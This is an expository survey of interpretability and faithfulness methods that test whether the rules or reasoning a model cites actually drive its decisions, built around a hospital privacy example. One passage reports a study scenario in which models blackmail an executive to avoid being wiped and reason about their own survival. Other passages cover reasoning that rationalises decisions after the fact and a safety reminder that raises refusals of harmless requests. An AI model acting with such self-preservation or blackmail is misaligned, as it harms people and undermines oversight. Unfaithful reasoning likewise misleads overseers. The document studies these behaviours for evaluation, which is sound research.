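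A model's reasons can also change depending on whether it gives them before or after it decides. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 short dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose whom to save. They told the models either to reason before deciding or to decide first and then explain. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, some about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and others about duties, such as treating everyone equally.

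About 62% of the models' reasons concerned outcomes when they decided first, compared with about 53% when they reasoned first. The second figure is close to even, although Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before the answer as favouring duties. Duties did lead in that reasoning for the dilemmas about gender and, narrowly, for those about social status. The shift towards outcomes in explanations given after the decision is much clearer, and it appeared in all four kinds of dilemma they tested.

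Models that decided first also saved the larger group less often (a score of 0.64, against 0.79 for those that reasoned first), even though they talked more about outcomes. Samway and colleagues suggest that these models decided by associations learned in training and then built a justification. Reasons written before the decision correlated more strongly with how often a model saved the larger group than reasons written afterward. The researchers say they cannot establish causality from this, and they did not edit any reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that, across six moral dilemmas, the level of moral reasoning in a model's explanation did not determine the action it chose.

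A principle can also appear too late in the reasoning to affect the decision. If the hospital's model writes "I should refuse" in its second sentence and mentions privacy in its fifth, the mention may have no effect. The tester can check this by making the model answer after each sentence and noting where the refusal rate rises.

### When a deleted idea comes back

When a tester removes a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model can write the same idea again. Suppose the model refuses the sister in 98 of 100 runs when the privacy sentence is in place, and in 94 of 100 when the tester resamples from just before it. This small difference may understate the sentence's effect, because 90 of the resampled runs mention privacy again, and 88 of those end in a refusal. Of the 10 that never mention it, only 6 end in a refusal. The tester needs many more runs that never mention privacy before drawing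 a conclusion.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, designed a method to address this problem. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their reasoning contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." For each of four models, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence.

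For each sentence, they also resampled from any point where a similar sentence reappeared, and counted the rounds until the idea stopped returning. They call this count the sentence's resilience. They then compared the model's decisions in runs that contained the sentence with its decisions in runs where the idea never returned.

Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type of sentence. Removing them barely changed the decisions, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as moving an even yes-or-no decision by two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one to email the executive a threat, mattered more. The simpler measure, which ignored whether removed ideas came back, gave similar scores to all types of sentence.

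Survival is a motive, not a moral principle, but the method would work the same way for a sentence about privacy. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding, since a model could pursue survival internally even if the sentences about it had no effect. They also tested only one blackmail scenario. Runs in which an idea never returns are not a random sample, which further weakens their comparison. Whatever led the model to drop privacy in those 10 runs may also have made it more willing to answer the sister.

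### Text the model would not have written

When a tester replaces a sentence, the new one may not fit the reasoning around it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, such as "But is that ethical?", into reasoning about blackmail and whistleblowing. The effects were close to zero, whether the sentences were handwritten, came from different models, or came from the same model in a different context. When they instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some targets blackmail stopped altogether.

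In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of the sentences it wrote itself. Part of the gap may be because a sentence the model wrote for that exact moment is probably more specific than a general expression of doubt. Either way, if a handwritten principle fails to change the hospital's decision, that is weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning.

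Asking the model whether anyone has altered its reasoning won't reliably reveal a bad edit. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected such changes with only very modest accuracy, and *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that models tend to say yes to questions like this. A better check is a placebo edit, in which the tester replaces the privacy sentence with a paraphrase. If the refusal rate changes, the editing itself is having an effect.

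Long planted arguments can change decisions more. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) had a language model write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They placed each argument at the start of 12 open models' reasoning and let the models continue. They counted only problems where the argument opposed the model's original view, because if the two had agreed, there would have been no change to detect. An output passed if the model's reasoning or answer changed and the model never switched sides without explaining why.

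About half of the outputs passed, with pass rates of 70% on legal questions and 28% on mathematics. Most failures were unexplained switches, such as when the reasoning argued for one answer and the model gave another. In the hospital example, the model would accept a planted argument for answering the sister and then refuse her anyway. However, the pass rate understates good behaviour in one respect. A model that points out the flaw and keeps its original reasoning and answer also fails under the researchers' definition, because nothing changed.

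The test is also hard to run on many commercial models. Han and colleagues note that these models often check that their reasoning is unaltered. When the researchers supplied the reasoning in a message instead, the models often treated it as the user's words.

Inserting a principle may change the model's decision only by making it more likely to refuse in general. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested a defence that places a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. With the reminder, one model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, complied with 31% of harmful requests instead of 71%, but it also refused 49% of harmless requests instead of 21%. The hospital tester should therefore also insert the privacy sentence into calls that the rule doesn't cover, such as a question about parking. If the model refuses those too, it is reacting to the sentence without applying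 the rule.

### Decisions settled early

Ri and colleagues also tested whether reasoning affects refusals at all. They gave four open models a mix of harmful and harmless requests and sampled eight pieces of reasoning for each request. They then kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each piece and had the model answer eight times from each of these points. They measured variation as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals at a given point. This is 1 for an even split, 0.19 for a 95-to-5 split and 0 if the model always decides the same way. The average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning.

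The researchers then looked for places where the reasoning swung from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or back. Between 15% and 34% of the samples had at least one. They generated 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after. Depending on the model, 71–92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the decision, and about three-quarters came when the model was already giving the same decision at least 95% of the time. Samples of this size would usually miss a shift from 50% to 60%, so some swings may have had modest effects. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the decision in the same direction as the reasoning.

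The reasoning must still settle some decisions, because *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the choice between refusing and complying varies much less when one particular piece of reasoning is held fixed. Much of this effect may come from the first fifth of the reasoning. To check this for the sister's call, the tester can cut several pieces of reasoning at that point and compare the decisions that follow. If some lead to refusal and others to an answer, the early sentences made a difference. If all lead to refusal, the call and the instructions probably settled the decision.

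Turning the reasoning off tests more directly whether it affects the decision. When Ri and colleagues compared 32 answers with reasoning and 32 without, the majority decision stayed the same for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. They could also predict the final decision fairly well from a model's internal activations at the first word of its reasoning.

If the hospital's model refuses the sister just as often without reasoning, the privacy sentence wasn't necessary for the refusal. The privacy rule may still have been necessary, because the model reads its instructions before it reasons and could apply the rule without writing about it. The tester has to delete the rule from the instructions to check whether it was.

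### What led the model to write the sentence

The opposite error can occur when the sentence does affect the decision, because something the model never mentions may have led it to write that sentence. Macar and colleagues took 40 exam questions on which a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", made a model more likely to give the wrong answer. They chose reasoning that never mentioned the hint and moved more and more of it into a prompt without the hint. The more they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced which facts and doubts the model wrote down, and those influenced the answer.

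They found something similar when a small model read identical résumés under different names and decided whether to offer an interview. On average across eight cases, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the model's reasoning statistically explained 77.5% of the difference between its decisions for a Black woman's name and for a white man's. For example, resampling might show that a sentence calling the candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. The stated reason would then be a real cause of the rejection, but the candidate's name would have made the model more likely to write it.

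Social pressure can work in the same way. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined moral judgments in which models gave in to a misleading nudge, such as an appeal to authority. In about 82% of these judgments, the nudge had entered the reasoning. In 16%, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the final answer followed the nudge. Editing the reasoning would show that it affected the answer in many of the first group, but not where the reasoning went wrong.

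The hospital tester can also move reasoning between prompts. The model first reasons about the sister's call with the privacy rule in its instructions. The tester then deletes the rule, keeps the reasoning up to and including the privacy sentence, and lets the model finish. If it still refuses, but answers her when both the rule and the reasoning are gone, the written reasoning was enough to produce the refusal without the rule. If it answers her despite the privacy sentence, the refusal probably needed the rule's text as well, though the mismatch between the reasoning and the edited instructions may also have affected the answer. To isolate the effect of a detail the reasoning doesn't mention, such as the sister's accent in a transcribed call, the tester keeps the rule, changes that detail, and counts how often the privacy sentence appears.

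## Checking whether the rule holds across the cases it covers

The hospital's model refuses the sister and cites the privacy rule, which applies to every caller. If that rule caused the refusal, the model should also refuse a cousin, a florist or a former colleague, and anyone who knows the cited reason should be able to predict those refusals.

### Choosing the cases

The tester should select calls that meet the rule's conditions, rather than calls in which the model cited the rule. The model refused on every call in which it cited the privacy rule, so a sample of those calls would agree with the rule perfectly even if the rule had no effect on its decisions. Evidence against the rule could come from calls in which the patient had asked for privacy and the model answered anyway.

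The tester keeps the privacy request fixed and varies everything the rule ignores. Combining five kinds of caller, four kinds of information, four tones of voice and five reasons for asking gives 400 calls. Some combinations will be absurd, and the tester can replace them with real calls.

Next, the tester deletes the privacy rule, keeps the other nine, runs each of the 400 calls ten times, and takes the majority decision for each call. This shows what the model would do without the rule, based on its learned judgment or the other rules. Suppose it refuses 340 calls and answers 60. The 60 are probably calls that sound harmless, such as the sister asking whether the patient has eaten dinner. The tester then restores the rule and scores the two groups separately. The table gives invented results for two models that behave identically without the rule.

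| | Refusals on the 340 calls it would refuse anyway | Refusals on the 60 calls it would otherwise answer | Agreement with the rule on all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 335 (99%) | 48 (80%) | 96% |
| Model Y | 338 (99%) | 6 (10%) | 86% |

Model Y scored 86%, but a model that never read the rule would score 85%. Only the 60 disagreeing calls distinguish the two models. One hypothesis is that the rule decides these calls, and another is that a habit of caution does. On the 340 calls, both predict a refusal about 99% of the time, so refusals there leave the odds between them unchanged, however many there are. On the 60, the rule predicts a refusal perhaps 95% of the time and the habit perhaps 5%, so one refusal multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 19. Similar calls aren't independent evidence, so 60 variations on the sister's call would count for much less than 60 different ones.

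Some of the 60 cases may be borderline, so the tester should run them again without the rule and compare the number of refusals with Model Y's original 6. If the rerun produces 5 refusals, the rule has had no detectable effect.

Model X's result shows that the rule can usually produce a refusal where nothing else would. This makes Model X's citations of the rule on the other 340 calls more credible, although on those calls the rule may have been only part of the cause or had no effect. There is little reason to trust Model Y's citations on any call.

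If the tester can't delete the rule, they have to guess at a rival explanation and write cases where the rule and the rival would lead to different decisions. Suppose the rival is "the model refuses callers who sound suspicious". The tester writes calls from charming people about patients who have asked for privacy, and calls from suspicious-sounding people on the contact list about patients who haven't. If the model refuses one of the suspicious-sounding callers and cites privacy, the citation is false, because the privacy rule doesn't apply to that call. A model that passes may still be following some other habit that the tester didn't think of.

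### One rule alone and among 57

The tester should keep the other nine rules in place because a model may apply a rule differently when it reads it with others. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, measured this effect in judge models, which decide whether another AI system's reply breaks a set of rules. They used 500 conversations and 57 short rules based on OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Six judges gave a verdict ("yes", "no" or "unsure") on the whole set and, in separate requests, on each rule alone. A reply that breaks any rule breaks the set, so the researchers counted a judge as inconsistent whenever its verdict on the set didn't match the most severe of its verdicts on single rules.

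With two rules drawn at random, the judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations. With all 57 rules, they were inconsistent on 40–80%.

In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the reply gives doses and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the reply as breaking the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

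When the judges had to list a verdict for every rule before giving the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list, so they were combining the verdicts correctly. But they applied the individual rules differently in the two settings. Depending on the judge, 65–79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate, and nearly all of these differences were toward leniency. Random variation doesn't explain the pattern, since disagreement between repeated runs stayed low as the number of rules grew.

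But the study can't show which verdict is right. A judge that sees only one rule may look too hard for a violation. If it wrongly flagged 2% of replies for each of the 57 rules, and these errors were independent, 68% of replies would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). Repeating the runs wouldn't remove errors that the judge makes every time. Many of the largest shifts also involved rules about matters of taste, such as "Be warm".

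Some of the most important rules shifted too, including "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". In a version that ranked the rules by authority, the researchers counted as inconsistencies only missed violations of top-ranked rules and violations that no single rule supported. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations.

These judges assessed other systems' replies, so the results don't show whether a model's own refusals came from the rules it cites. They do show that a tester who finds 98% compliance with the privacy rule alone can't assume the same figure for the full list.

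### Predicting the next decision

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how well an explanation predicts other decisions. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly altered question, and predicts what the first model will answer to the altered one. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

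gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 0.0955 / 0.275 = 0.35, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, which they handled separately, the altered questions were real entries that differed from the original in at most two features. Averaged over five predictors, the models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

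Moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%. For some models the explanations made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30%. For the ten models reported in detail, 6–15% of explanations across all datasets led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The principle requires the car to continue in both versions, while a preference for saving women predicts both choices.

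A positive gain is weaker support for a citation than it looks. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33% depending on the model family, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. The drop was consistent, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

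The predictors too often expected an altered question to change the answer, and part of the benefit also came from correcting this bias. When the answer had stayed the same, one predictor wrongly forecast a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. An explanation could probably help in this way just by making the original answer sound firm.

The hospital tester can use the same measure by showing a predictor the sister's call, the refusal and a new call, with and without the citation. The 60 disagreeing calls are the useful ones, because on the other 340 a predictor that always guesses "refuse" is nearly always right, so the citation can barely improve its accuracy.

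### What else moves a verdict

In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, one narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him. DeepSeek V3's explanation was that he had tried to influence her decision instead of respecting her autonomy.

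He had done that in both versions. If respect for autonomy had decided the case, the models should have blamed him both times. His confidence might make him look less considerate, but DeepSeek gave a different reason.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such explanations are rationalizations that follow the verdict. That is plausible, but their evidence is that the language of the explanations changes along with the framing. This would also happen if the new framing changed the model's reasons, and those reasons then led to the verdict.

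The way the researchers asked for the verdict affected it more than most changes to the story did. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts, and so did moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the part of the input that developers usually control. Both figures are well above the rate at which verdicts changed on plain reruns. When the models received only the dispute, with no request for a verdict, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. That last figure is rough, because another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and two people doing the same sorting agreed on only 66% of a sample. A hospital tester should still run the 400 calls in the format the assistant uses in service, because a form that demands "REFUSE" or "ANSWER" may produce different decisions from a telephone conversation.

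Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed facts that people consider morally relevant but kept the rule and the two possible actions the same. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang's leader, which the rule "Do not kill" forbids. The researchers wrote versions of such dilemmas that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. They put 302 dilemmas and their variations to 22 models, 60 times per version, varying the question format and the order of the options.

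In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it in the altered versions, mostly by 5–15 percentage points. The models that had kept the rule most consistently shifted about as much as the others, so high compliance on the original dilemmas doesn't mean a model will resist these pressures.

The study has no placebo edit. Extra text in favour of breaking the rule might shift the answers just by giving that side more space, though this is less likely when the only change is from strangers to family. A shift of 10 points also leaves most decisions unchanged. The shift shows that the rule alone doesn't determine the decisions, but the rule may still influence them strongly.

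### Defeated rules and idle rules

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, and the respondents' answers shifted too, by 8 to 12 points on average. Many people think a good moral rule should sometimes give way, for example to prevent a death, and this is the main objection to testing a rule by whether the system follows it consistently. A decision that goes against the rule may mean that the rule had no influence, or that something else overrode it, as the duty to report overrode the therapy assistant's privacy rule.

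A case from Liao and colleagues could be either. A woman who feels "a bit buzzed" is in a car with her much drunker husband, who is driving, and an AI system tells her to take over. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the reply using only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it found a violation. When it used all 57 rules, it found none, and its reasoning on that rule was that the reply encouraged safe behaviour. The full list includes the rule about preventing imminent harm, which may have overridden the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but the part of the judge's reasoning printed in the paper doesn't mention a conflict between the two.

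To find out, a tester removes the fact that supposedly defeated the rule and keeps everything else the same. In this case, the husband is now sober, and the reply still tells the woman to drive. If the judge now finds a violation when given all 57 rules, the danger probably defeated the rule. If it still finds none, the danger wasn't needed to excuse the reply, and the rule may have no effect on the judge's decisions.

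The tester should also write down the exceptions before seeing any decisions. The hospital's written privacy rule has none, but suppose the managers say that staff have always made exceptions for court orders and for callers the patient named when she asked for privacy. Each exception needs a triggering fact that someone can check without knowing what the model decided, such as a name on the privacy form. "Unless disclosure is reasonable" has no such trigger, so a defender could apply it to any call the model answered. The list should also state which rule prevails when two conflict, and what decision follows. Two people then apply the list independently to the 400 calls, and the tester reports any calls they disagree on as unclear, separately from the main score.

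The ranked version of the 57 rules is a useful model for the wording. It gives every rule one of five levels of authority. A rule doesn't apply, and so can't be violated, when it conflicts with a higher-level rule or instruction, or when a later instruction at the same level replaces it.

Written priorities don't guarantee consistent decisions. Ranking the rules made three of the six judges significantly more consistent and two significantly less. Liao and colleagues had better results with a program that repeatedly rewrote the rules to remove ambiguity, but they tested it with only one judge. Its two best rewrites, which added explicit priorities and exemptions, made the judge consistent on 18% and 21% of conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4% where it had been consistent.

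If the tester finds a possible exception only after seeing the results, they should check it against every call it covers. Model X answered 12 of the 60 disagreeing calls and refused the other 48. Suppose 9 of the 12 callers it answered had mentioned an emergency, and a defender proposes that the rule has an emergency exception. But emergencies came up in 20 of the 60 calls, and the model refused 11 of those. With the exception, the rule matches the model's decisions on the 9 emergency calls it answered and the 37 ordinary calls it refused. That is 46 of 60, compared with 48 without the exception. A narrower exception, such as one for emergencies the caller can confirm, might fit better, but the tester would need new calls to test it.

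## Following a rule through a model's internal computation

Model X refused most of the calls that it would have answered without the privacy rule. So the rule's text changed its decisions, but this doesn't show how. The model may have checked whether the patient had asked for privacy and refused because she had. Or the rule may have made it more cautious about any file that mentions privacy. A tester with access to the model's internals can investigate this by changing the computation partway through.

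### The parts of a model and three ways to change them

A language model splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each of the model's few dozen layers adds something to every hidden state. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how a rule at the top of the prompt can affect an answer at the end. Neurons work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. The weights determine what the heads and neurons do, so changing a weight affects every later run, while changing a hidden state, head or neuron affects a single run.

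Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Suppose the hospital's model refuses the sister in one run because the file contains a privacy request, and answers her in a second run where the file has none. If copying a value from the second run into the first makes the model answer, the value it replaced was necessary for the refusal. If copying a value from the first run into the second makes the model refuse, that value was sufficient to produce a refusal, at least in combination with the rest of the second run.

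Ablation replaces a component's value with zero or with its average over many prompts. If the refusal disappears, it depended on that component. If the refusal remains, the component may still have contributed, because other components sometimes take over after ablation.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states. If this makes the model refuse, the direction is enough to cause a refusal, but the model may not have used it when it refused the sister. Strong enough steering could make a model refuse even a harmless request, such as a question about parking.

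One advantage of patching over the other two methods is that its replacement values come from a real run. Substituting an average or adding a direction can create a hidden state that no text would produce.

### Separating the condition from the answer

To follow the rule "if the patient has asked for privacy, refuse; otherwise answer", a model has to check whether the condition holds and then give the matching decision. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked for these two steps inside three small open models, using the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number.

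The two steps are hard to separate because they normally change together. With the number 7, the condition is true and the answer is "dog", while with 3, the condition is false and the answer is "cat". If copying a hidden state from the second prompt into the first changes the answer from "dog" to "cat", that state could represent either "the condition is false" or "the answer is cat". The researchers therefore also used a swapped rule, which gives "cat" for numbers above 5 and "dog" otherwise.

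The table gives the predictions when the tester copies a hidden state into a run with the original rule and the number 7, where the model would normally answer "dog".

| Prompt copied from | Its condition | Its answer | Prediction if the hidden state carries the condition | Prediction if it carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | False | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | True | Cat | Dog | Cat |
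| Swapped rule, number 3 | False | Dog | Cat | Dog |

Thavarasa and Sukumar copied the hidden state of the last token, one layer at a time. In the English prompts for Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, layers 20–22 seemed to carry whether the condition was true. When the state came from a prompt with the swapped rule, the answer never changed if that prompt's condition was true, but changed in 97–100% of cases if it was false. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, with changes in 99% of cases for a true condition and 0% for a false one. The model apparently had the result of the comparison by layer 20 and started turning it into a word at layer 23.

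The researchers ran the test on all three models in six languages. They had decided in advance that the swapped rule with a false condition must change at least 60% of answers, and the swapped rule with a true condition at most 20%. They applied this criterion at the layer where copying from the original rule had the largest effect. Seventeen of the 18 combinations of model and language met it. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, reached 57% at that layer but met the criterion two layers earlier.

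A patch can also change an answer by damaging the computation. The researchers therefore counted a change only if the two permitted answers together still had at least 30% of the probability. With this safeguard, random values of the same size changed about 2% of answers.

The second step was harder to isolate. The researchers trained a procedure to find a small part of the hidden state that, when copied, switched the answer between "dog" and "cat". Copying this part switched the answer on every test prompt, but with a rule about "fox" and "owl" it switched at most about 1% of answers. In Gemma-3-4B, it still worked for "dog" and "cat" when the prompts were in Tamil or Chinese. The procedure had found something tied to those two words rather than a general way of carrying out a rule's decision.

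A hospital tester could make the same mistake with a part of the hidden state that switches the model between "refuse" and "answer". Before treating it as part of how the model follows the rule, the tester should check that it still works when the instructions say "decline" and "tell" instead.

### From numbers to moral rules

This experiment comes close to the test a cited rule needs. Editing a call changes what the model reads, and deleting the rule changes its instructions, but patching at the right layer changes only the model's conclusion about whether the rule's condition holds. If the hospital's model then answered the sister, its refusal would have depended on that conclusion. Prompts with a swapped rule would help show that the patch changed the conclusion rather than just inserting the word "answer".

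The study's rules are synthetic, so only the prompt connects the number to the answer, and nothing else favors "dog" over "cat". Moral rules are harder to test this way. A request for privacy probably affects the model's learned judgment too, so a patch would change the input to both the rule and that judgment, as adding consent did for caller A.

The model may also fail to follow the swapped rule. Thavarasa and Sukumar discarded items if the model answered any of the four prompts incorrectly. If the hospital's model doesn't follow "if the patient has asked for privacy, answer; otherwise refuse", the tester has no valid run to copy from.

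The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the animals with "block" and "allow", and with "flag" and "approve", but the condition was still whether a number exceeded 5. They list "if the request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise answer" as a real rule of the same form, but did not test it.

The middle layers might instead carry the number itself, not the result of the comparison, since a copied 3 would also produce "cat" under the original rule. The researchers argue against this, partly because changing the hidden state at the number's own position stops having an effect by layer 20. They say a test with two thresholds would settle it, but they did not run one. For example, a tester could copy the hidden state from a prompt with the rule "greater than 3" and the number 4, where the condition is true, into a prompt with the rule "greater than 5" and the number 2. The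 answer should be "dog" if the hidden state carries "true", and "cat" if it carries the number 4.

### How much the rule's text contributes

Another approach starts from the rule's text and measures how much that text adds to the decision. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so a researcher can calculate the part that comes from the rule's tokens and subtract it. The prompt stays the same, and any information from the rule that has already passed to other tokens remains there.

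Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, followed rules through the internal computation of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rules specified the format of a response or which items to select, include or omit. In the cases they examined, 100% of responses followed the required format. When they removed the rule's contribution, 2–5% did.

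They also weakened the contribution gradually and measured the difference in log-probability between the word required by the rule and its strongest competitor. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median difference was 4.62 at full strength, 5.00 with a quarter removed, −0.38 with half removed, and −16.25 with everything removed. Removing the whole contribution changed 77–84% of the key words, depending on the model, while a comparison intervention on other text changed 17–32%. The rule's contribution was therefore necessary for many of these choices, though the models could lose some of it without changing their answers.

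To test sufficiency, Chen and colleagues paired each prompt with one whose rule required something different. They took the difference between the two hidden states at the end of the prompt and added it to the run with the different rule. In 98% of cases, the model's next token changed to the one chosen under the original rule. Differences from a mismatched rule did this in 15% of cases, and differences without rule content in 8%. This is strong evidence that adding the difference could produce the original choice. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the difference carried the chosen word and not the rule, like the part of the hidden state that only worked for "dog" and "cat".

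When a model had broken a rule without any intervention, however, amplifying the rule's contribution by up to 16 times never made the model choose the required word. That word typically trailed by more than 11 in log-probability, and amplification closed only a small part of the gap. The same method corrected up to 44% of cases where a model had failed to use a fact from the prompt. So a rule's text can affect a model's computation without being enough to determine the decision.

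In the hospital example, the tester could remove the contribution of each of the ten rules in turn and measure how much the probability of refusing the sister changes. If removing the privacy rule's contribution has no more effect than removing the parking rule's, there is little evidence that the privacy rule caused the decision. The test is not conclusive, because a rule can also act indirectly through other tokens. In the three models, the direct path carried 74–88% of the effect of changing a rule. The test also treats the rule's text as a whole, so a large effect would show that the model used the text, but not that it applied the rule's condition.

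### Learning when a neuron matters

The methods so far start with a known rule. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) instead look for neurons that affect a behaviour and then learn a rule for when each one matters. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers that a layer's neural block adds to the hidden state. They ablate a neuron by replacing its value with its average over 256 prompts.

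Testing every neuron separately would be slow, since one of the smaller models had 43,008 candidates. The method instead ablates a whole group at once. If the effect is too weak, it skips the group, and otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half. On arithmetic and on harmful requests, this took about 2% as many ablations as exhaustive searches. It found 129 of the 133 neurons with the strongest effects, but only 791 of all 1,198 that mattered. A neuron missing from the results could therefore still have a moderate effect.

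In the arithmetic test, models solved problems with numbers up to 299. The learned rules used readable features, such as whether the first number was divisible by 3 or the result was between 175 and 200. For Qwen2-7B, the method found 135 influential neurons. For 114 of them, the learned rule predicted fairly well which new problems would flip after ablation, with a correlation of at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers selected and scored the rules on all the eligible problems, only 41 reached that level. Rules usually score better on the data used to choose them, so this drop is reason for some caution about the 114.

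For every problem Qwen2-7B had solved, ablating at least one of the neurons made the answer wrong, and for 73% of the problems it had got wrong, ablating one made the answer right. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the neuron performed the arithmetic, since removing it may have disturbed or unblocked some other process. Sovrano and colleagues say their ablations provide evidence that a neuron is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

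A tester could use this method to check a citation without assuming that it is true. The tester would find neurons whose ablation turns the hospital model's refusals into answers, then learn rules that predict which calls flip. Flips that occur when the patient has asked for privacy would support the citation, while flips that occur when the caller mentions an insurer would support a rival explanation. The rules can only use the features the tester supplies, so these have to include features for the rival explanations.

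The timing of the ablation also matters. In the main experiments, the researchers ablated neurons only while the model wrote its answer. This method found no reliable neurons in a separate test, where models judged whether one sentence followed from another, so the researchers had to ablate while the model read the prompt too. A tester would need to do the same for a model that applies the privacy rule as it reads the call.

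### When an edit changes the question

An internal edit can appear to change a model's moral priorities when it has done something simpler. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) shows this with small models built for the purpose. In their task, a community group can run only one of two workshops. It has promised to run one, but the other would help more people. The models learned to keep the promise in every such conflict.

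These models could also answer two factual questions, about which workshop the group had promised and which would help more people. A separate column of weights told the model which question to answer. Ji copied the column for "which helps more people?" over the column for "which should the group choose?" and left all other weights alone. For any pair of workshops x, this means:

edited model(x, "which should the group choose?") = original model(x, "which helps more people?")

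In 12 separately trained models, the edit raised the share of conflicts in which the model chose the larger group from 0% to 100%. A conflict counted only if the model made the same choice with the workshops in either order. Random edits of the same size raised the share to 0.28%. The models still answered all the factual questions correctly, but this was guaranteed because the edit didn't change the weights for those questions.

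The edited models were only reporting which number was larger, which Ji calls task substitution. They seemed to have learned to value benefits over promises because every conflict in the test rewarded choosing the larger group. The test therefore couldn't distinguish a new moral trade-off from a simple count.

Ji then scored the same answers against a more demanding target, under which a model should keep the promise if the other workshop would help only one or two more people, and break it if it would help three or more. The edited models chose the larger group in 100% of the large-gap conflicts, as required, but kept the promise in 0% of the small-gap ones. For example, they dropped a promised workshop for four people in favour of one for five. The substitution was visible only in the small-gap conflicts. Ji did this analysis after the experiment, and the edit had not been designed for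 the new target, so the result shows a weakness in the original test more than a failure of the edit.

A second set of models explicitly scored each workshop as the number of people helped plus a weight for the commitment. After training, this weight was about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. The workshops compared in the tests never differed by more than six people, so a model that read the numbers correctly always kept its commitment. Ji lowered the weights to 2.5 and 4.5. A promised workshop for three people then scored 5.5, which is more than an unpromised workshop for five but less than one for six.

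| Edit | Ordinary promise, gap 1–2: kept | Ordinary promise, gap 3–6: chose larger group | Formal pledge, gap 1–4: kept | Formal pledge, gap 5–6: chose larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Promise weight only | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both weights | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
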